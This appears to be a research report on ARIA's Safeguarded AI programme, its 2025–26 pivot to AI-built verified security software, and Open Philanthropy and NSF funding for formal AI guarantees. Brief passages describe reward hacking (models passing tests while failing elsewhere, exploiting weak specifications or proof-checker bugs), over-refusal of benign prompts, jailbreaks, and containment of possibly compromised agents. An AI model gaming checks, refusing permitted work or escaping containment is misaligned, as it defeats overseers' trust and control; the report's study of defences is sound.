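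Giacobbe's project applies such certificates to temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. This language can express requirements like "after every power cut, the supply returns", as well as "the room never reaches 30 degrees". In the gatekeeper, an AI model would propose the score and the platform would check it. The University of Birmingham received £596,349 for 12 months, according to the autumn edition of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024). The list gives no project names, but Giacobbe's is the only theory project at Birmingham.

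Topos Research UK received £475,116, also for 12 months, for David Jaz Myers's work on the language itself. His project, *Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI*, uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things connect and combine. A double category has two kinds of connection. One can represent the wiring that joins systems, such as a power station and the hospitals it supplies. The other can relate a detailed model to a simpler one that allows every behaviour the detailed model allows.

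The mathematics establishes when the two kinds fit together. Suppose ten hospitals each have a complicated model of their electricity use, and each model implies a demand between 2 and 3 megawatts. A grid engineer would like to replace each model with that range, conclude that the ten hospitals together need between 20 and 30 megawatts, and rely on the result in a proof. Adding ten ranges is easy, but a general theory also has to cover the much harder cases where the parts influence one another, change over time and come from different sciences. Matteo Capucci, an independent researcher, led a companion project on specification languages. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still lists all three projects as active.

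### The platform and public deliberation

Once the theory teams had defined the language, software companies were to turn it into a platform. ARIA offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams. Part of the money was for the "backend", which would store models and specifications, track changes and check certificates. If a proof failed, the backend was to return a counterexample or a useful error message so that an AI model could try again. The rest was for interfaces that would let engineers with no training in category theory read a model, correct it and monitor whether incoming data still matched it. ARIA required the code to be open source so that parties who distrust each other could check the same certificates.

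The platform could check whether a system met a limit of one in 10,000, but not whether that limit was right. ARIA therefore set aside £3.4 million, with another £1 million to follow, for "sociotechnical integration", research by lawyers, economists and social scientists on who should decide such questions and how. Dalrymple first placed this work under machine learning and later moved it to scaffolding.

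ARIA suggested, for example, that teams adapt the societal risk curve from nuclear safety, which shows how often society will accept accidents that kill at least a given number of people. It might allow ten deaths once in a thousand years but a thousand deaths only once in ten million years. This would fix the weakness in Dalrymple's example, where the number of victims makes no difference. ARIA had promised guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. These industries can estimate accident rates from decades of operation, but a new AI system has no such record.

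ARIA chose six teams. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick would study how to combine conflicting preferences about safety. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would work on AI that follows the law. Giacobbe joined a second project, on verifying an AI system's safety without exposing private information.

### Machine learning and Yoshua Bengio

The second objection was that AI that provably meets a specification would be too expensive to compete. The machine-learning strand was to answer this by training a controller that, at least in simulation, outperformed uncertified ones and coped better with unexpected events. It would take existing frontier models and the scaffolding strand's language and platform, and adapt the models to four tasks: helping experts write world models, drawing consistent conclusions from those world models, verifying that a plan is safe, and training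 controllers that hand over to a cautious backup when verification fails.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known machine-learning researchers and a co-author of the position paper, joined the programme as Scientific Director in 2024. He advised on the science while Dalrymple remained in charge. Applicants to the machine-learning strand who missed the first deadline could still discuss their ideas with the programme team, including Bengio.

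A revision of the thesis allowed weaker guarantees in this strand. The original plan required sound bounds, which are never lower than the true risk. The revision also allowed estimates that approach the true risk as computing time increases, provided that the system actively searches for worst cases. Such an estimate can still be far too low whenever the computation stops. The change admitted level 7 on the position paper's scale of verifiers, just below the levels classed as strong. Bengio has long worked on neural networks that estimate probabilities in this way, though ARIA did not attribute the change to him. The concession was sensible if exact proofs turned out to be infeasible, but it gave up part of what distinguished the programme from better testing.

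ARIA wanted to give £18 million to one UK non-profit for all of this work. Companies and universities could not host it directly, but they could set up an affiliated non-profit. ARIA set this rule because a method for making AI meet any specification would also work for a harmful one. For the same reason, it wanted tight security in this strand, in contrast to the open-source platform.

Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders. They had up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organisation, such as how its board would work and how it would resist pressure to make a profit. Before that competition, ARIA offered £1 million to up to five teams to spend three and a half months each preparing a full proposal.

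### Applications

The third objection was that nobody would use safeguarded AI even if it worked. To answer it, ARIA looked for an organisation that would run a safeguarded system in its everyday operations. In the applications call, ARIA asked for problems that scientists already understood in principle, that came in small and large versions, and whose safe automation could be worth billions of pounds.

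ARIA deliberately left out verified software. It acknowledged that software suited a simplified gatekeeper very well, but said that the AI community already considered verified software possible and valuable. This reasoning follows from ARIA's mandate to change what people think is possible. The exclusion meant that the programme took on the physical world, where critics of guaranteed-safe AI have their strongest arguments, instead of software, where proofs were most likely to succeed.

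The first phase paid for pilots. Teams would interview possible customers, collect data and write models by hand, because the AI tools did not exist yet. Their specifications would then serve as benchmarks for the whole programme.

HASH, a start-up led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, received £818,134 for a 15-month pilot on pharmaceutical supply chains, starting in December 2024. For the project, called Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management (SAILS), HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI.

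An AI system might decide how much of each drug a warehouse should order. The world model would have to describe production, transport delays and demand, and the specification might limit the probability that a hospital runs out. Supply chains are a good test because companies already measure most of these quantities, but a pandemic can disrupt production, transport and demand at once. The team has since been working with industrial partners to build and test products. Its reported results answer the first phase's questions about what customers need and which problems to choose. They do not yet show that a guarantee holds in a working supply chain.

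### Budget and timetable

ARIA's calls for proposals account for £56.8 million of the £59 million. The last column of the table adds up the awards over £25,000 in the agency's three quarterly lists for July 2024 to March 2025. These lists give the programme but not the strand, so awards are assigned to strands by recipient, date and length.

| Strand (2024–25 numbering) | Call | First phase | Planned later phase | Signed by March 2025 |
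|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory (TA1.1) | April 2024 | up to £3.5m | £1.9m | about £5.5m |
| Platform: backend and interfaces (TA1.2 and TA1.3) | February 2025 | £14.2m | none | none |
| Sociotechnical integration (TA1.4) | October 2024 | £3.4m | £1.0m | about £1.0m |
| Machine learning (TA2) | April 2025, June 2025 | £1.0m | £18.0m | none |
| Applications (TA3) | August 2024 | £5.4m | £8.4m | about £4.8m |
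| Total | | £27.5m | £29.3m | about £11m |

The figure for later applications is slightly uncertain because ARIA gave £8.4 million in the summary of its call and £8.2 million further on. The theory total excludes an Oxford grant of £89,484 that appears twice in the list, probably by mistake. ARIA still spent over 50% more on theory than it had announced for the first year, which fits the larger number of projects.

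ARIA planned to spend £33.2 million of the £59 million budget on machine learning and the platform. By March 2025 it had signed no awards for either and had committed only about a fifth of the total budget. Starting with many small grants was prudent, since the theory might have failed, but it left the most expensive work until late in a programme with a fixed end.

The June 2025 timetable was tight. The theory teams were due to deliver the full definition of the language in September 2026, and the platform teams were due to finish implementing it in August or September 2027. The application teams had to deliver products or real pilots by the end of 2027, so they would have had the finished platform for only about four months. They could have worked with prototypes before then, but any serious fault in the language would have emerged with very little time to correct it.

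The plan also relied heavily on the machine-learning organisation, which was to train the AI models, approve the platform's requirements in May 2026 and take over maintaining the code in 2027. The £18 million award, which ARIA cancelled in late 2025, therefore mattered to every other strand.

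## ARIA's change of course in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 ARIA stopped the competition for the £18 million machine-learning award. Over the following months it dropped the second phase of applications, changed the programme's director and turned towards software security, a field it had deliberately left out of its first applications call.

### The cancelled competition

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November. Shortly before applications closed, he told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that he could stop it, but he quickly agreed, as did the chief executive, Ilan Gur.

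A funder with a review panel might well have let the competition run and then felt obliged to pick a winner. ARIA acted faster, but this was hard on the applicants, who had already spent months on their proposals.

Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. First-phase projects, such as HASH's work on drug supply chains, could run to their planned end, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

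### Faster progress in general AI

The £18 million organisation was meant to adapt frontier models to write world models, check plans and train controllers. By late 2025 Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of these abilities soon without ARIA's money. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he stressed that he was responding to a trend across four or five models.

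ARIA illustrated the trend with data from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then uses those times to estimate the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% "time horizon" of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

This evidence is about general ability in software. It doesn't measure whether a model can find a proof, or whether its world model of a power grid leaves out a common cause of blackouts. In the new thesis, Ammann relies on similar evidence, including an AI model that rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The original toolkit defined what the rewrite had to do, but nobody has an equivalent reference for a power grid. The cybersecurity call of May 2026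 cites more direct evidence, the vericoding results of Bursuc and colleagues.

The decision was still reasonable, because AI companies were improving their models anyway and an £18 million laboratory would have struggled to keep up with them. But the award was also meant to have a non-profit with strict governance develop the methods for ARIA's secure facility. Better commercial models do not serve that purpose, and ARIA has announced no replacement for the non-profit.

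### Less hope for a gatekeeper

Ammann's second reason is that timely international consensus on using gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to what AI can do. She does not say which events changed her assessment. In Dalrymple's game model of cooperation, the sooner unrestricted AI becomes valuable, the harder it is to persuade companies and governments to give up most of the profit for years. This may be one cause of the political change she describes, though neither she nor Dalrymple makes the connection.

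Another reason ARIA gave for dropping the cyber-physical phase is that it now considers "falsified" the idea that high-risk dual-use AI, meaning AI with both beneficial and dangerous uses, might not become openly available. The phase's applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of supplying AI, in which a customer would receive a certified controller for one job but never have access to the powerful model that produced it. This greatly reduces the danger only if developers don't also offer the powerful model to the public. If they do, a grid operator who buys a certified controller is still exposed to attackers who use the unrestricted model.

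ARIA attributes this conclusion to the pace of AI progress, which by itself doesn't determine what companies release. ARIA's examples of what AI can now do to software are more persuasive. In the cybersecurity call, Ammann reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine.

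ARIA changed course before anyone had built the system that would have tested guarantees for physical systems, so none of these reasons shows that such guarantees don't work.

### A new director and a new thesis

Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director in spring 2026. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (30 April 2026) treats the handover as routine. Directors normally serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and Dalrymple had served almost three. He stayed on as a technical advisor. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before its launch, so its outlook changed little.

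Dalrymple's views have moved further. *Alignment with Awakening*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from after the handover, quotes him as having been "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys". He discusses why he has lowered his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe to 5%. He also discusses his turn towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, as a route to aligned AI. ARIA has not connected the handover with this change of mind.

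Ammann published the second version of the programme thesis in May 2026. It moves the £18 million from machine learning into the toolkit. Technical Area 1, formerly "scaffolding", is now "tooling". The old Technical Area 2, machine learning, is gone, and applications, formerly Technical Area 3, are now Technical Area 2. The programme is still due to finish at the end of 2027. By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for tooling, but still had some left for applications.

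### Tools for AI agents

The original toolkit was mainly for controlling physical systems. Dalrymple wanted the larger version to also cover software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and even fairly informal knowledge.

The theory teams are still designing a common language for world models, specifications and certificates. Ammann wants it to describe systems whose possible states are neither finite nor discrete. The only restriction is that the set of states must be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it. On the number line, a piece is compact if it is closed and bounded. Temperatures qualify because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2, −3 to 3 and so on cover every number.

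The platform will store models and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, so that many AI agents can work on them at once. Suppose a model of a small grid records a demand of 26 megawatts and a capacity of 30, with the rule that demand must never exceed capacity. One agent adds a hospital that needs 3 megawatts, which raises demand to 29. Another agent, working on its own copy, retires a 3-megawatt generator, which cuts capacity to 27. Each change obeys the rule, but together they leave the grid 2 megawatts short. Ordinary version control would merge both if they affected different lines of a file. Ammann wants a database that can require a proof with each change and identifies the broken rule when changes conflict.

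If agents write the proofs and a small program checks them, people can concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also pays for interfaces that point reviewers to edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann hopes a small human team could then supervise a much larger group of agents. Lawyers and social scientists would work on related problems, such as how a regulator can confirm that a proof applies to a particular system when the developer wants to keep the details private.

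Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the toolkit. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to write code that passes those tests but fails elsewhere, a form of "reward hacking". This is much harder when the reward depends on a proof that covers every case, although a model could still exploit a weak specification or a bug in the proof checker. Training on the toolkit would also make the companies' next models better at operating it. ARIA can encourage companies to use the tools by releasing them as open source, but it cannot make them do so.

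### The HACMS precedent

Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first field for applications partly because formal verification had already succeeded there, in a DARPA programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). DARPA is the US military research agency that ARIA is partly modelled on. According to ARIA, in the programme's best-known test, two pilots flew a Boeing Unmanned Little Bird helicopter in 2014 while elite hackers tried to take control of it. The hackers failed, although experts had once called the programme's goal impossible.

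The verified components included the seL4 kernel, which keeps programs apart so that an attacker who takes over one cannot use it to reach the others. This claim concerned only the software, so HACMS needed no model of weather or pilots. The flight is good evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers in a real vehicle, but not that a proof could keep a helicopter from crashing in a storm.

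Kathleen Fisher, who started and led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, but the new direction seems to predate her appointment. Gur approved the cancellation, and by November 2025 Dalrymple was already proposing a formally verified firewall as the toolkit's first big demonstration. He argued that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. He also expected faster feedback from information technology than from physical industries.

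Verification remained labour-intensive despite HACMS. seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Ammann hypothesises that AI can reduce this labour enough to make such security practical at scale.

### The cybersecurity call

In the £20 million call, which opened on 20 May 2026, Ammann argues that attackers have the advantage only because of how people build software today. She limits the claim to "pure cyber" attacks, which consist only of sending data to a machine. Such an attack works by driving code into a state its designers did not intend. If a proof confines the code to its specification, the attacker cannot drive it into such a state.

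That conclusion holds only if the specification is right and the hardware behaves as assumed. The claim also doesn't cover deceived employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels, such as a chip's power consumption. Ammann estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so stopping all of them would still leave most of the cost. She responds that defenders could then spend their limited resources on the rest.

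ARIA offered about £2.5–3.5 million each to between three and six "blue teams", which build and verify security software, and £2–3 million to one independent "red team", which attacks it. The work runs in eight-week sprints:

- For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it has stated security properties.
- In the seventh week, the red team tries to break it. It has been able to watch the whole development process.
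- In the eighth week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

A typical blue team has two to four people, so one building phase provides 12 to 24 person-weeks. At seL4's pace, that would produce about 80 to 160 lines of verified code. The targets are far larger, so teams can spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. Over the seven or eight sprints that fit the schedule, this spending could amount to around half of an award. Ammann warns applicants that proposals that do not make AI central are unlikely to be competitive.

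One suggested target is a verified server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. The server would have to handle every possible input as the published standards require or reject it, and it would open a session only after a valid login. The proof would assume that the cryptographic library and the operating system work correctly. SSH suits this approach because the team can use the existing standards instead of inventing a definition of safety. Although those standards are published, earlier researchers found that mature SSH programs violated parts of them.

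The red team exists because a specification can be incomplete and a threat model can miss a real route of attack. But the team has just one week per sprint to test all the components, so a failed attack is modest evidence of security, even if the attackers know the system well. ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for mistakes without a time limit.

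### Awards by December 2026

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects. According to Ammann's programme page, they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The projects were due to start on 1 September, so a team that started on time would have finished one sprint by late October.

Eight blue teams at the advertised rate would cost between £20 million and £28 million, which would use up the call's budget before ARIA paid a red team. Either the awards are smaller than advertised, the eight include the red team, or the budget has grown. ARIA also invited a second round of applications, with a deadline of 31 October and applicants to be notified on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. In early December, ARIA listed no awards from that round on its funding page and promised dates for the next one.

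The programme's overall figures are also hard to reconcile. The two cancellations freed about £26 million and the old plan left about £2 million unallocated, but the extra tooling money and the cybersecurity call come to £38 million. ARIA still gives the total as £59 million, so it has probably spent less than planned on other strands, or some of these sums overlap.

### Verified software or guaranteed-safe AI

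A verified SSH server written by an AI model fits the position paper's definition of guaranteed-safe AI. The world model consists of the rules of the programming language, the assumed behaviour of the hardware and the messages an attacker can send. Dalrymple and colleagues gave AI that translates code as one of their examples. But this is close to the easiest case, and ARIA excluded it in 2024 because the AI community already considered it possible. ARIA now has to show that it can verify much larger systems much more cheaply, which is a worthwhile but different aim.

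The 2024 plan claimed that AI with a quantitative guarantee could run a system such as an electricity grid better than existing methods, and that demonstrating this would help persuade the world to keep powerful AI behind gatekeepers. The cybersecurity projects test neither claim. If they succeed, they will show that AI can make large proofs practical, which the original plan also needed, but not that people can model a grid accurately enough or agree on how much risk its users should bear. If AI agents can't verify a server whose rules are already public, guarantees for grids and hospitals are probably a long way off.

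Two of the suggested targets come closer to the original gatekeeper. In one, every message or command from an AI model would have to pass a series of checks before leaving the system. The proof would show that nothing can bypass the checks, but not that they recognise harmful content. The other is an environment where an AI agent can use only the files, tools and network connections it has unforgeable permissions to use. Ammann assumes that an attacker may have taken over the agent, and aims only to limit what it can reach. An agent with permission to send email could still send a harmful email. Both targets would provide useful protection, and proving that they work as specified would be much easier than proving a bound on the probability that an AI system hurts someone.

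The theory strand has kept more of the original aim. In August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the strand's 22 projects as active, among them Giacobbe's certificates and a project at Oxford on certifying AI agents in the world. The seven closed projects included one on verifying neural networks and one on learning theory. The closures may be unrelated to the new direction, since at least some theory contracts ran for only 12 months.

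The new plan also depends more on AI models that ARIA does not control. The proof checker protects users from false proofs, but Ammann accepts that how much agents can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether the programme should assume frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

She still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, and has raised the possibility of another call in 2027. The programme is due to finish at the end of that year, so any team funded through that call would have less than twelve months to build a world model, prove something about it and find an operator willing to use the result.

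## Open Philanthropy's grants for formal guarantees

Between 2017 and 2025, Open Philanthropy made five identifiable grants with a plausible connection to formal guarantees for AI. They total about $7.2 million, of which $5 million went to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The total is small next to the $160 million that the grantmaker, by then called Coefficient Giving, gave to Resolution in 2026.

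| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Stanford University (Percy Liang) | $1,337,600 | AI safety and alignment, with verification among four possible topics |
| July 2022 | Stanford University (Clark Barrett and Scott Viteri) | $153,820 | AI alignment |
| April 2023 | National Science Foundation | $5,000,000 | Regranting to research on ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems |
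| February 2025 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (Daniel Kang) | $615,000 | Zero-knowledge proofs for outside evaluations of AI models |
| May 2025 | Atlas Computing | $100,000 | Exploring topics in technical AI safety and developing proposals |

The total is generous, because only the NSF grant has guarantees of safety as its stated purpose.

### Direct grants

The 2017 grant supported Liang, a computer scientist, and about three graduate students for four years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, he planned to choose among four topics: resisting adversarial attacks, verifying the implementation of machine-learning systems, building models that estimate their own uncertainty, and giving AI systems goals in natural language. Verifying an implementation is closer to the zlib theorem than to a proof about a trained network's behaviour.

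Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems mattered most, but chose to leave his agenda open and discuss the differences as the work went on. It also wanted to train younger researchers and establish AI safety as a field. The grant is therefore better evidence of confidence in Liang than in verification. Open Philanthropy later gave his group another $1.5 million without mentioning verification.

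Liang's group did publish proofs about neural networks during the grant period, though that does not establish that the grant paid for them. The proofs concern adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. The simplest case is a linear classifier that chooses between two digits by comparing their scores. Let f be the wrong digit's score minus the right digit's, so the classifier is correct when f is negative. If an attacker changes each pixel by at most ε, f can rise by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two digits' weights. With f at −0.5, ε at 0.1 and a sum of 3, the worst possible result is

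−0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = −0.2.

This is still negative, so no attack of that size can succeed.

Neural networks are harder to certify because the effect of each pixel depends on the others. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) calculated an upper limit on that effect for networks with one hidden layer, and trained a network to keep the limit low. The network misread 4.2% of unaltered handwritten digits. The certificate showed that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could raise the error rate above 35%. This guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it is weak, and the true worst-case error rate could be much lower than 35%. Later that year, the same researchers' *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) introduced a tighter method that also works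 on deeper networks that weren't trained for the certificate.

Open Philanthropy also made at least ten grants, worth about $4.0 million in total, for research on adversarial robustness and adversarial examples. The largest, according to Good Ventures, was $1.43 million for Aleksander Madry at MIT. Some recipients had worked on certificates. Zico Kolter, who received $330,000 at Carnegie Mellon, had co-written a certified defence at the same time as Liang's group, and Aditi Raghunathan received $343,235 after moving to the same university. The table leaves these grants out because their stated purposes mention only robustness, which researchers can improve by training a model on known attacks without proving anything.

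The table includes the Barrett grant because he works on formal verification, although Open Philanthropy described the grant's purpose only as research on AI alignment. Barrett co-wrote the position paper with Dalrymple and others, and helped create Reluplex, an early tool for proving properties of neural networks.

Kang's grant, for work on zero-knowledge proofs, is a borderline case. These proofs are a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. According to Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits*, the aim was to let a developer and an outside evaluator confirm facts about a model while keeping its weights secret. A developer could prove, for example, that a particular model scored 95% on a safety test, but the evidence of safety would still come from the test.

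The smallest grant, about 1% of the five-grant total, went to Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that studies how formal specifications could steer AI. Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing — Research Exploration* gives the purpose as exploration and the development of concrete proposals for possible later funding. Open Philanthropy classed the grant as capacity building.

### The partnership with NSF

Open Philanthropy's largest identified payment for formal guarantees before 2026 was $5 million, given through a government agency, the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The money went to the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which NSF ran in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A "learning-enabled" system, such as a self-driving car, has machine-learning components.

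NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two rounds, of which Open Philanthropy's grant would cover about a quarter. Universities and non-profit research organisations in the United States could apply for up to $800,000 over three years for a "foundation" project, or up to $1.5 million over four years for a "synergy" project.

NSF ran the peer review and decided who got the money. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process, read anonymous reviews and receive the projects' annual and final reports, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. The partners had agreed on joint goals for the programme, which gave Open Philanthropy some influence over what researchers proposed. But it lacked Dalrymple's power at ARIA to back a project most reviewers would reject.

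Open Philanthropy does not explain in its short grant announcement why it chose this route. One likely attraction is that $5 million helped to create a programme four times that size, with NSF's staff and reviewers doing most of the work. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) make a more general case for public money in *Science of Safe AI*, a report on a workshop for the programme's researchers. They argue that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, which makes it a good subject for academics with government funding.

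### What applicants had to show

Every proposal had to do six things:

- Justify the choice of learning components.
- State in plain English what safety means for the whole system, either mathematically or in terms of evidence from experiments.
- Explain why that kind of safety is critical.
- Identify the assumptions about the environment on which it depends.
- Provide at least partly automated techniques for establishing how far the system has the required properties.
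- Test those techniques rigorously in simulations, prototypes and actual systems, which could be small-scale versions.

Three of these requirements resemble the components of guaranteed-safe AI. The definition of safety corresponds to the safety specification, the environmental assumptions to the world model, and the techniques for establishing safety to the verifier. NSF published the call in February 2023, more than a year before the position paper named the approach.

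NSF and its partners wrote that verifying safety guarantees for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible". They expected researchers would often have to establish safety using data generated systematically from realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" operating environments. As evidence, researchers could offer mathematical proof, but they could also support their analysis with experiments.

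Suppose a team generates 3,000 driving scenarios at random and a car handles all of them safely. If the car failed in 0.1% of such scenarios, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The team can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This figure applies only to scenarios like those the generator can produce. The team reduces this problem by making the scenarios pessimistic, with more bad weather and dangerous drivers than a car would normally meet.

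The partners knew that no generator includes everything, so they asked for better ways to monitor systems in use for unexpected hazards and behaviour. They also wanted methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models, since testing from the outside might miss some faults. They would consider the programme a success if developers could explain informally why a system was safe to deploy, and back the explanation with rigorous evidence that the system met a precise specification.

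This standard was reasonable for systems with large neural networks, which are hard to prove things about. But it means the $5 million was not reserved for formal verification. The call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, who are the main reason Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs.

### Projects and later awards

NSF announced the first awards on 31 October 2023. Eleven projects received $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. Going by the summaries from NSF, about five sought a mathematical guarantee of some kind:

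- Harvard University, on theoretical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour.
- The University of Pennsylvania, on robots that learn from logical specifications.
- The Universities of Illinois and South Carolina, on autonomous systems that adapt safely to unexpected changes.
- The University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University, on yes-or-no and numerical measures of safety.
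- UCLA and the University of Illinois, on verifying and enforcing safety constraints.

The other six worked mainly on monitoring, stress tests and safer learning methods. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for instance, generated rare but realistic scenarios to make self-driving software fail, then improved the software to prevent the same failures. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley studied learning-based control of power systems, the field where Dalrymple later hoped to demonstrate a gatekeeper.

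If NSF spread Open Philanthropy's money evenly, and the second round had the same mix as the first, about $2.3 million of the $5 million supported projects seeking mathematical guarantees. This estimate is rough because the projects differ in size and some combined proofs with experiments.

The Pennsylvania project shows how the two can be combined. ASSET Center's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* describes a plan to teach a robot kitchen tasks such as cooking pasta. The researchers write a specification in a logical language and use visual examples to teach the robot the specification's terms, such as "boiling water" or "spilling". The robot monitors its own work, and the team sets up situations in which the robot is likely to fail. A proof about the specification would still depend on whether the robot recognises a spill correctly, which the team has to test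 by experiment.

The second round's awards began in 2024. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study systems that combine software and physical equipment, lists two that run from October 2024 to September 2027. Tianyi Zhang at Purdue University is working on testing, debugging and repairing self-driving cars' software in near-collisions. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech is working on a joint project that combines learning that uses an explicit model of the system with learning that doesn't.

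The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the agenda for the February 2025 meeting, lists talks by other grantees on robots that help older people live at home and on the safety of graph neural networks. Neither subject matches a first-round project, so both projects were probably funded in the second round. The Harvard project's talk was titled "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". Watermarks are hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. A proof that a strong version is impossible can be as useful to a funder as a new guarantee, because it saves the funder from paying for methods that cannot work.

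### A verifier for neural networks

The team at UCLA and the University of Illinois develops alpha-beta-CROWN, one of the leading tools for proving properties of neural networks. Its bounds are tighter than interval bounds, which grow too wide because they treat related values as independent.

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Suppose z lies between −1 and 1, and part of a network computes

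y = ReLU(z) − z/2.

The true range of y is 0 to 0.5. Simple intervals give −0.5 to 1.5. Alpha-beta-CROWN instead encloses the ReLU between two straight lines, (z + 1)/2 above it and αz below it, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the upper bound, the terms in z cancel:

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 − z/2 = 0.5.

The lower bound is

y ≥ αz − z/2 = (α − 1/2)z.

If α is 0 or 1, this bound lets y fall as low as −0.5. If α is 1/2, it gives y ≥ 0, which is exactly right. The tool searches for good values of α.

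In larger networks the bounds may still be too loose. The tool then splits the problem into two cases, one where a particular z is positive and one where it is negative. In each case the ReLU is a single straight line, so the bounds become tighter. The "beta" part of the method adds the extra condition, such as z ≥ 0, to the calculation. Splitting on 30 ReLUs could produce about a billion cases, so the tool needs tight bounds to rule out most of them early.

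In *Formal and Empirical Robustness of Control Systems and LLMs*, Hsieh, Zhang and Chang (2025) attribute one part of the tool's development, its support for general functions beyond ReLU networks, to the NSF project. This support matters for control systems because a proof that a robot stays safe has to cover its equations of motion as well as its neural network.

Alpha-beta-CROWN won the yearly verification competition from 2021 to 2024. Ladner and colleagues report that it came first again in 2026, ahead of twelve other tools. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so a fast tool that produced false proofs would have done badly. These results are strong, but the project was improving an established verifier that was already winning before NSF announced the grant, so it accounts for only part of the tool's success.

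The project had much less success with formal guarantees for language models, although its title referred to "sequential generation", which includes writing text. By early 2025 its work on them was mostly empirical. The researchers built a benchmark of 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but are not, to measure how often models refuse reasonable requests. Across the models they tested, refusal rates for safe and harmful prompts had a correlation of 0.878. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that most models become safer largely by refusing more requests of both kinds, which is a useful finding about safety training but not a formal guarantee. They also studied "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, even though the call had excluded security against adversaries.

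Other teams face the same difficulty. Alur and colleagues report that strong formal bounds on language models' behaviour are hard to achieve in practice.

### Smaller and compressed networks

Hoang-Dung Tran at Nebraska and Weiming Xiang at Augusta wanted to establish whether an autonomous system meets its specification and to measure how safe it is. A numerical measure is useful when researchers can't produce a yes-or-no proof. Alur and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems than worst-case ones, though probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and may fail when conditions change. Participants at the workshop also worried that worst-case analysis could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

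*Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025), a report on the project's progress, describes two ways to make verification easier. One replaces a large network with several small ones, each responsible for part of the system's range of behaviour. Xiang tested this on recorded handwriting movements, comparing a network of 200 neurons with several networks of 20 neurons each. The small networks needed between 0.08% and 3.6% of the large network's computing time, depending on the shape, and gave tighter limits on where the movement could go.

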